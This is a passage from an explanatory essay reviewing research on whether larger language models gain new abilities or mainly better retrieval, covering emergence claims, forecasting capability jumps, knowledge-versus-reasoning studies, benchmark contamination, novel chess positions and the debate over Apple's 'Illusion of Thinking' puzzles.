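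As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose it goes from 20% to 50% to 80% over three sizes. The average over many runs climbs steadily, but a lab that trains one model at each size will probably see failure at the smallest size and success at the largest, with even odds in between, and report a jump. Labs almost never train a large model more than once, so some of the jumps of 2022 may have been luck. There was also one real threshold: networks with a single layer never managed the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. But the minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

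### Sudden changes during training

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model trains. In "grokking", a network memorises its training examples, trains for a long time with no visible progress, and then starts to get new examples right. Induction heads, parts of a network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, can also appear suddenly. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much better models predicted a random sequence the second time they saw it. In Pythia, a family of public models with saved copies from throughout training, this advantage went from 0.02 to 9.7 between one saved copy and the next. The advantage is measured in the same units as loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

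These changes need their own explanation, but they are weak evidence about scaling. Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters all learned to copy after about 2.1 billion tokens of text. Someone who compared only the finished models would find the ability in all three and see no jump.

Overall performance can improve smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that text consists of many small skills, and that a network learns each of them separately. If a network learned thousands of skills abruptly but at different times, its average loss would still fall smoothly. For the same reason, progress across a large set of job tasks could be gradual even if progress on each task were sudden.

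### Better use of the prompt

Another explanation is that large models had gained one general skill rather than dozens of separate ones. Krakauer and colleagues describe the argument that the reported abilities come from in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions). Both improve predictably with size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* relied mainly on prompts with examples, so a model that was better at using examples would have improved on many unrelated tasks. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with models that had only pretraining, and concludes that scale makes models better at using expectations formed from their training data but does not create emergent behaviour.

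A change of prompt alone can produce a jump in performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. The models already had most or all of the ability, but testers' earlier prompts hadn't brought it out.

Attributing new abilities to in-context learning is a limited argument against them, because learning a task from three examples is itself an ability that small models mostly lack. If the task is familiar, the examples may only indicate which stored template to use. But the model has to work out the rule for an unfamiliar task, and calling that "in-context learning" doesn't settle whether the ability is new.

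### What complexity scientists mean by emergence

Krakauer and colleagues object to how the word "emergent" is used. In complexity science, a property is emergent when a system's parts organise in a way that permits a new and much shorter description. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and mass without tracking individual molecules. A sudden change, such as a sharp rise in test scores, is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to look inside the network and find compact internal structures that account for its performance.

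Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite view. He argues that abilities such as recognising a cat belong to the network as a whole and that nobody can derive them from its individual neurons, which makes them emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics or biology. He thinks people debating scoring and loss thresholds miss this. But his criterion seems too easy to meet. A memorised poem may also be spread over many parameters, so a model that only retrieves could still have emergent abilities in Havlík's sense.

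The definition Krakauer and colleagues prefer is more useful here because it distinguishes a table of sums from a procedure for adding. It is also much harder to apply. They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence is unproven.

### Predicting the jumps

If jumps come from smooth changes underneath, researchers ought to be able to forecast them. For models that still score at the level of guessing, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to do it. Finetuning, or further training on examples of the task, makes the bend appear in weaker models, and more examples move it further. They described performance as

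$$\text{performance} = A \cdot \max(E - L, 0) + B$$

where $L$ is pretraining loss, $B$ is the level of guessing, $A$ is the slope after the bend and $E$ is the loss at which the bend comes. They finetuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve for how $E$ moves, and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four standard tests the predicted bend came within 0.1 of the true loss. In the best cases they could predict it using models with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

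That is little advance notice when labs plan tenfold increases. The method also needs a specific task with training examples, so it can't reveal an ability nobody thought to test.

Ordinary extrapolation often fails as well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, got worse, fluctuated, or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. One test of common sense had an erratic curve in one research group's experiments and a smooth one in another's, which gave the models a different number of answer choices.

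Some irregularity may come from badly tuned small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied training settings such as the learning rate and found that small models are far more sensitive to them than large ones. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 combinations for an accurate one. If researchers tune all their models equally casually, the small ones will do worse than they could, and the improvement from small to large will look bigger than it should. Better tuning doesn't settle whether abilities appear suddenly, however. Lourie and colleagues accept that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, but say that those abilities are often hard to predict.

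A loss threshold like the one at 2.2 would be a useful warning of new abilities, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes looking for more of them. However, the 2.2 figure applies only to one mix of text and one tokenizer. It would also not reflect what training after pretraining adds, which matters a good deal if GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss.

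The most precise forecasts so far concern timing within a training run. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random seed and watched for a simpler component that forms before the induction head. This component appeared a median of 975 training steps earlier, about 15% of the run. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on ten new runs of a wider network and ten in a different artificial language. The predicted intervals contained the true time in all ten of the wider-network runs and nine of the ten runs in the other language.

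In a language where the simpler component was useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs that Howe had set up so that the induction head couldn't form. Adding a second signal removed the false alarms. So forecasting works in very small networks when researchers already know the mechanism, but nobody knows the mechanism by which a model learns to write a proof. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and can't yet say whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

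### Sudden is not the same as new

The mirage result does not show that larger models are only better at retrieval, though it can look that way because optimists have cited jumps as a sign that models gained something new. Rescoring can show that accuracy per token rose smoothly from 0.80 to 0.99, but not whether the model remembered those tokens or worked them out. Schaeffer went further than the rescoring does when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, that bigger models perform better but that he and his colleagues had no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

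An ability can be new even if it develops gradually. A model that slowly gets better at carrying digits, until it can add numbers that appear nowhere in its training data, has learned a procedure. An ability can also appear suddenly without involving any reasoning. For example, a model's score on a multiple-choice exam can jump once it learns to answer with a letter, because it can then report facts it had already stored. Even recall of a single memorised fact, such as a date, can seem to appear suddenly when the test accepts only the exact answer.

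The version of the strong scaling hypothesis that requires sharp, unpredictable jumps could fail even if larger models do learn to reason, because they might learn gradually. The addition networks are more informative than most of the curves from 2022 because they were tested on numbers longer than any in training, where a stored table of sums would not have helped. This choice of test questions made the result evidence of a general method, and the evidence would have been just as good if every run had improved slowly.

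## What larger models gain: stored facts or reasoning

Researchers can score knowledge and reasoning separately in models of different sizes to find out what extra size adds. Tang Jie, who co-founded the Chinese AI company Zhipu and co-wrote Du and colleagues' study of loss thresholds, said in August 2026 that parameters store knowledge while computation drives reasoning. If he is right, a larger model mainly knows more, and it reasons better only because it also computes more. The effects of parameters and computation are hard to separate because a larger model normally does more arithmetic for every token it writes.

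### Recall of facts

The evidence is clearest for stored facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated service looked up each reference in bibliographic databases. Nobody can deduce a paper's title and authors, so the task is close to a pure test of retrieval. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the references are both real and relevant.

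Across 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size, and this trend accounts for 79% of the variation between models. The smallest model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, produced 215 references, of which the service could verify 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

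Smith and colleagues also fitted a formula that takes account of the topic:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of papers published on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Doubling the model's size adds about 0.45 inside the brackets, about as much as having nine times as many papers on the topic. Larger models also recall more obscure work. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. By the formula, raising the second score to 0.90 would take tens of trillions of parameters.

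The formula explains only 60% of the variation across models and topics, and models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so they could only estimate how often a topic appears in it from the number of papers on that topic. Smith co-founded the service that graded the references, though his co-authors checked its grades against those of human reviewers and found 94% agreement.

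A model can get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two of which asked for the fact in reverse (which band played its first gig at this club?).

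In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Failures to recall a stored fact became more common as the models grew, peaking at 33% of all facts even when the model could reason first. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because the 1-billion-parameter model had stored at most 15% of the facts and so couldn't fail to recall more than that. The scoring also widens the gap between stored and known facts, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but counts as known only if it passes all four tests for knowledge.

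But much stronger models have the same problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet such models failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately. When they reasoned before answering, this fell to 11–12%. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored.

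This doesn't fit well with Tang's division of labour. Each of these questions takes only one step, so the extra computation probably helped the models retrieve facts rather than deduce them. Calderon and colleagues compare this to recalling a name on the tip of your tongue by thinking about related things.

### How much reasoning first helps

If reasoning before answering improves a model's score, the size of the improvement might measure how well it reasons. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried this on 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each model took the MMLU exam twice, once giving only the letter of its answer and once writing out its reasoning first. They treated the immediate score as knowledge and the difference between the two scores as reasoning. The Llama models show the pattern (all figures are percentages, except the gain, which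 is in percentage points):

| Parameters | Immediate score | Score after reasoning | Gain | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 35.1 | 35.1 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 |
| 3 billion | 52.4 | 55.9 | 3.5 | 35.9 | 25.9 |
| 8 billion | 60.3 | 65.7 | 5.4 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 70 billion | 81.1 | 82.4 | 1.3 | 38.1 | 7.2 |

Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the score for immediate answers rose by 21 points, while the gain from reasoning shrank by 4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that size improves knowledge more than reasoning, and that reasoning improves mainly up to about 8 billion parameters. Most of that improvement came from reasoning changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

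The shrinking gain is weaker evidence than it looks. When the models answered immediately, the 8-billion-parameter model got 40% of the questions wrong and the 70-billion-parameter model got 19% wrong, so the larger model had about half as many errors to correct, and the questions it missed were probably harder. Correction rates are also hard to interpret on an exam with four options, because a model that replaced every wrong answer with a random letter would correct 25% of them.

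More seriously, the method counts everything a model does before its first token as knowledge. A larger model may be able to work through two steps of a physics question internally and immediately give the right letter. That would raise its "knowledge" score and leave less for the written reasoning to add, so a model that reasons better could get a lower reasoning score.

The results also depend heavily on the subject. In mathematics, reasoning before answering added 6 points for the smallest Llama, 23 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 16 for the largest. In political science, it lowered the models' average score by 3 points.

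Size wasn't what limited the correction rate, either. Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B have the same number of parameters and come from the same company, but QwQ had extra training in reasoning. Qwen corrected 34% of its wrong answers and QwQ corrected 55%. (Whether such training adds a new ability, and how much of recent progress it explains, is a separate dispute.)

### Spending computation on parameters or on text

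A lab with a fixed training budget must choose between a larger model and more training text. With $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, for example, it can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. If knowledge requires more parameters than reasoning, the best choice should depend on which the lab wants.

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, starting at $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. They looked for the best model size on each of 19 sets of test questions. For the same compute, the best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for code.

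The training mix could have caused this difference, because 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues tested this at the smallest compute budget by varying the mix, raising each kind of text in turn to more than 80%. For both skills, the best model size grew as the share of relevant text increased. But at equal shares, it was still larger for factual questions than for code. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code, which fits the compression argument.

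This experiment is limited evidence about what larger models gain. It compares two uses of the same amount of training compute, a larger model or more text, and a skill that benefits more from extra text can still improve with model size. Code is also an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, because much of programming is remembering the names of library functions. The experiment measured how much probability each model gave to the reference answer, without running any programs the models wrote.

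### Memorising and generalising

Researchers can teach models invented facts and see what the models infer from them, instead of sorting existing questions into knowledge and reasoning. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and arranged them in a family tree in which closer relatives share more properties. They mixed sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely" into the training text of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion.

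One property appeared with a single entity and never with its closest relative. A model that had learned the family tree should extend the property to that relative more readily than it extends the properties of more distant entities. The models did this, but the effect was weaker in the larger ones, even though all were trained on the same invented facts. Among the Pythia models, the larger ones also memorised the facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to store each fact separately, while a small one has to save space by learning the groups.

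The larger models may have been right to generalise less, so this result is weaker support for the retrieval view than it first appears. The facts appeared in every batch of text for 5,000 training steps and the relative never appeared with the property, which is some evidence that the relative doesn't have it. In the same study, models generalised more when they had more ordinary training before seeing the invented facts. A lab that scales up the model and the text together might therefore see no loss of generalisation.

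Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. In one, 100 arbitrary tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to compare two of them. In the other, the tokens stood for numbers that the model had to add on a scale that wraps around, like hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible questions, and the models trained on half of them.

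When the examples were rare, only the larger models learned the tasks. They also did well on questions kept out of training, so they had learned something general about the order or the addition. This comes close to a clean test of scaling, in which the model grows while the data stays the same.

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which each task consists of features, and a network has room for a limited number of them. The value of learning a feature is

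$$u = \pi\lambda$$

where $\pi$ is how often the task comes up and $\lambda$ is how much the feature matters to it. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and in each task the features matter in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. One with room for five starts to learn it.

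Larger models also forget less between rare examples. In a small model, training on ordinary text overwrites what the last rare example taught, so the model has to start over with the next one. A large model keeps some of what it learned and builds on it. When the same number of examples came in bursts separated by longer gaps, the models learned the comparison task less well, as this explanation predicts.

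Here memorising helped the models to generalise, because they had to retain the examples long enough to learn what they had in common. That may also explain why the two experiments disagree. Sobotka and colleagues repeated their facts in every batch, so small models had little chance to forget them, and eight entities are few enough to memorise one by one. The other experiment had thousands of questions in each task, so learning the rule saved far more of the model's capacity.

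Still, Huang and colleagues used tasks with simple rules, and nobody knows whether the result extends to long chains of reasoning. Increasing model size also made up for a shortage of examples, which is less impressive than making an impossible task possible. Huang and colleagues point out that showing a model more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger.

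### Longer problems

Larger models can also carry a procedure further before they make a mistake. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string contained an even or odd number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list. The researchers generated the problems at random, with up to 500 elements each, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data.

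The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with the problem's length $n$, as $e^{-n/\nu}$, where $\nu$ roughly measures how long a problem the model can usually handle. For addition, $\nu$ rose from 26 in the smallest model to 364 in the largest. If each number in the list carries the same independent risk of error, that risk fell from about 3.7% to 0.3%.

Across the five models, $\nu$ for addition grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69. At that rate, a model twice as large can handle lists about 1.6 times as long, and a model ten times as large can handle lists nearly five times as long. Laber and colleagues call this diminishing returns because length grows more slowly than size, but the gain is still large in practice.

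It is less clear that the gain is in reasoning. Adding 300 numbers uses the same stored procedure as adding three, repeated more times. The larger models' correct answers weren't systematically shorter, so these models probably followed much the same procedure with fewer mistakes. They also improved at finding an item by its position, which takes little reasoning, so part of the gain may come from keeping track of long inputs. Even so, any long chain of reasoning needs this kind of reliability.

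*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) looked for changes inside the models instead. It compared the lists of numbers that represent text in the final layer of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using questions on law, science, code and mathematics. For legal questions, the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in these lists fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. For code, it fell by 20%, and the representations formed clearer clusters. For mathematics and science, it hardly changed.

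Anderson concludes that scale restructures reasoning in some fields but not in others. But he counted the directions at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so his figures describe how the models represent the questions and don't measure whether the answers were right. The larger Llama is better at school mathematics than the smaller one, yet the count shows no change there, so it misses at least some of what improves.

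### Extra depth without extra parameters

Tang's claim would be easier to test if researchers could add computation to a model without adding parameters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size* (2025) by running text through the same four layers three times, which gives the network 12 layers of successive computation with the parameters of four.

To measure reasoning, they trained models on artificial word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in different classrooms. The test problems took 15 operations to solve. There are more than 90 trillion possible solution templates, far too many for a model to store. The ordinary four-layer model, with 50 million parameters, solved 46% of the problems. Running its layers three times raised this to 62%, compared with 61% for an ordinary 12-layer model with three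 times the parameters. (With only 500 test problems, the last two scores are effectively a tie.)

One experiment measured knowledge by having models memorise a sequence of 640,000 random numbers. No rule generates such a sequence, so a model can only store it. Ordinary models with more parameters memorised more of it, but reusing a model's layers made almost no difference.

This is the best evidence for Tang's claim, and it affects how to interpret the other comparisons, because larger models usually have more layers as well as more parameters. Some of their advantage in reasoning may come from taking more successive steps per token. A smaller model could also take more steps by reusing its layers or writing out its reasoning.

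The experiment has some gaps, though. The models that memorised numbers had only 5 to 20 million parameters and were separate from those that solved problems. Zhu and colleagues also chose a sequence just long enough to fill the smallest model, assuming two bits per parameter. The largest model may have had so little left to memorise that extra depth couldn't have helped it. More depth didn't always improve reasoning either, and in one set-up accuracy was lower with 32 layers' worth of steps than with 16.

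Parameters store operations as well as facts. Repeating a layer helps only if its parameters already encode a useful operation. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, extra parameters let models learn rules from examples that were too rare for smaller models to learn from. Tang's claim fairly describes what extra layers do, but it leaves out how a model learns the operations it uses.

### Where researchers draw the line

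The claim that larger models mainly gain knowledge also depends on what researchers count as knowledge. Roberts and colleagues used parts of MMLU to test knowledge, while Yang and colleagues used the same exam to test both knowledge and reasoning. Many exam questions need both, since a student has to remember a formula and then apply it. A single score can't show whether a larger model got such a question right because it had learned the formula, become better at algebra, or seen enough similar questions to have a template.

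Released models also rarely differ only in size, which complicates comparisons between them. Four of the five models that Laber and colleagues tested were built on Qwen, but the largest was built on Llama. Anderson compared an 8-billion-parameter model from Llama 3 with a 70-billion-parameter model from Llama 3.1. In Smith and colleagues' test, Llama models consistently did better than expected for their size, and Gemma and Qwen models did worse. The same problem affects comparisons of larger and newer models on real job tasks.

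Researchers can avoid it by training the models themselves, but then they can afford only small ones. None of the models that Roberts, Huang or Zhu and their colleagues trained had more than 8 billion parameters. Companies often don't disclose the size of their best models, so outsiders can't place them on any of these curves. Yang and colleagues' finding that reasoning stops improving at about 8 billion parameters is especially risky to extend to current models. Most of the models they tested had no special training in reasoning, and QwQ, which had such training, gained five times as much as the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

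## Tests on altered and unfamiliar problems

Researchers can test a model of any size for retrieval by giving it a problem it can't have stored. They usually take a problem that models solve well, keep its logic, and change whatever a model might remember. For example, if the problem is about a taxi that charges 5 dollars plus 3 dollars a mile, they could change the numbers, replace "taxi" and "mile" with made-up words, or add an irrelevant detail, such as that the driver is 41. A model that works out the answer should do about as well as before, while one that recalls it should do worse.

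To test for retrieval, an altered problem must be no harder than the original, as with Kambhampati's renamed planning problems. It must also differ enough that a stored template won't solve it, so changing only the numbers is a weak test.

### Contamination

Altered problems became popular because the questions and answers of most well-known tests are online, where developers collect training text. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list several ways test material can enter training data. Developers may collect a test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. The examples they use to teach models to follow instructions may resemble test questions, and some labs may include the questions on purpose. Deleting exact copies still leaves paraphrases and translations in the data.

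If the training data is public, researchers can search it for runs of words from the test. Otherwise they have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. A model that has memorised an answer tends to give it an unusually high probability, and may do worse when the question is reworded. Researchers can also hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to restore it. The wording of a wrong option is usually impossible to deduce, so a model that supplies it was probably trained on the question.

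Reddy and Karmakar used three methods to test six models on the MMLU exam. Web searches found 13.8% of 513 questions along with their answers. In a separate sample of 100 questions, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the questions described things indirectly instead of naming them. On average, a model restored a hidden word from the question, or at least half of a hidden wrong option, for 72.5% of the 513 questions.

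Reddy and Karmakar conclude that contamination is pervasive, but their evidence is weak. They compared the hidden-word results with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary. That baseline is too low, because guessing a missing word from its context is close to what pretraining teaches. Some MMLU options also follow a pattern that anyone could complete, such as "True, False" and "False, True". DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing, while its developers report about 90% on the same exam. The test set-up probably failed to extract many of its answers. Reddy and Karmakar calculated their estimate that contamination adds 4 points to scores by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, rather than by measuring the effect.

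Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that people did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The 2024 questions had been online for longer, so models were more likely to have been trained on them. The comparison covers only two exams of 30 questions each, but it includes human scores, which most contamination studies lack.

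### The first altered tests

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave the renamed Blocks World problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4 had solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the renamed ones, while o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the renamed ones. Some of the renamed problems had been public since 2022, so the researchers also tried random strings of letters as names, and o1-preview solved 37%. Renaming still lowered its score a lot, but a model that only had templates about blocks couldn't have solved 37% of the randomly named problems.

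In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks instead of the names, for example by having models add in base 9 or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the usual versions. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school maths problems into templates and varied the names and numbers, which usually lowered models' scores by a few points. Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered the weakest models' scores by about 65 points and o1-preview's by about 17.

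On both the renamed and the padded problems, o1-preview, the best model of 2024, lost much less accuracy than some earlier or weaker models. This is consistent with improved reasoning. But o1-preview differed from GPT-4 in its training and in how much computation it used before answering, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

Chess offers a way to estimate how familiar a problem is without seeing the training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, prepared three sets of 500 positions:

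- The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- The near-familiar positions came from ten random legal moves by each side from the start of a game, and none was in the database.
- The random positions had both kings and up to ten more pieces a side on random squares.

Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess engine far stronger than any human then measured how much the move lost, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum. The table gives average losses. The averages for the GPT models are calculated from the percentage changes that Pleiss and colleagues report.

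| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 584 | 852 | 987 |
| GPT-4o | 171 | 552 | 898 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 52 | 493 | 846 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss fell by 70% in familiar positions, 11% in near-familiar ones and 6% in random ones. All three GPT models made illegal moves in at least 70% of the random positions when they reasoned little or not at all. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, the figure is 65–68% if their moves are read in a second notation that they also supplied. The GPT models' legal moves in random positions were no better than legal moves picked at random. Gemini made illegal moves in 52% of random positions and 0.2% of familiar ones. Claude did so in 72%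 and 2.2%, but many of its answers to random positions ran into a length limit, and excluding those answers lowers the 72% to 54%.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that scaling seems to strengthen models' memorised knowledge rather than improve their ability to adapt. They also suggest that written reasoning mostly helps models retrieve what they know.

The first conclusion depends on comparing the models with GPT-5's reasoning turned almost off. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the loss falls by 93%, 87% and 67%. Progress is still slowest on random positions, but the reduction there is 67% rather than 6%. GPT-5 used a lot of test-time compute to achieve this, about 17,000 tokens for each random position.

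The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker still. Going from minimal to moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by about 40 centipawns per move in familiar positions and about 547 in random ones, where it had the least to retrieve. Pleiss and colleagues prefer relative gains because GPT-5 had little room to improve in familiar positions. By their measure, 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 23% in familiar positions and 4% in random ones. In centipawns, the reduction per 1,000 tokens was larger in random positions, at about 32 compared with about 12 in familiar ones.

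They also point out that reasoning raised the ratio of GPT-5's losses on random positions to its losses on familiar ones from about 16 to about 25. But a large ratio doesn't show that a player lacks a general grasp of chess. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised engine that learned by playing against itself, had a ratio of nearly 14, with average losses of 4 to 54 across the three sets. It never made an illegal move and played far better than any of the language models.

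Besides being unfamiliar, the random positions have the side to move in check far more often, in 54% of cases compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. A player in check must get out of it, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not allowed. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions where it was in check and 0.9% of the others. Much of the apparent difficulty with novel positions is therefore a failure to notice or answer a check.

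No people played these positions. Pleiss and colleagues argue that someone who knows the rules would slow down on strange boards but still follow the rules, and they cite an experiment in which novices and experts had error rates below 1% when looking for checks in an unfamiliar notation. That task was much simpler, however, and the models had to reconstruct the whole board from a line of letters and numbers. A fair comparison would have people reconstruct it from the same line, without seeing a board.

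Some of the result holds despite these objections. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o still made illegal moves in 33% of the near-familiar ones and 52% of the random ones, although the rules were the same in both. Models that answer almost immediately don't reliably apply even simple rules to unfamiliar material, but GPT-5 could mostly do so once it had time to reason.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models had their own failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They used four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with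 someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other puzzles were Blocks World and a game of swapping red and blue checkers.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. On the shortest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. On longer ones reasoning helped, but past a certain length both kinds of model solved almost none. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

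A comparison between two puzzles best fits the retrieval view. Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online. But the puzzles also differ in difficulty, because a simple rule gives every next move in Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing takes some searching.

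Lawsen (2025) made three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. First, long solutions could exceed the models' output limits, and one model had written that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked models wrong for not finding one. Third, when Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

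Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the collapse came well before any output limit. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, and the first mistake came at around the 40th. Lawsen's own estimate puts a full 12-disk solution within the limit, so the models had room to finish, though they may have stopped early for other reasons.

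Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explained models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length wasn't the only cause. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that held four people, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The larger boat allows a simple routine that the model can repeat until everyone is across, while the smaller one leaves few ways to solve the puzzle. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

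The programs that models wrote for Lawsen are also weak evidence about reasoning, because code for Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a model can write it from memory. But they do suggest that the models knew the method and had trouble carrying it out reliably. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish 31 moves in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8%, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks about once in 30,000, so a constant error rate can look like a collapse on a graph. It doesn't explain everything, because Claude made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks than with ten. Still, failing a long puzzle doesn't show that a model can't reason, since most people would also slip somewhere in 255 moves done in their heads.

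### New problems from known skills

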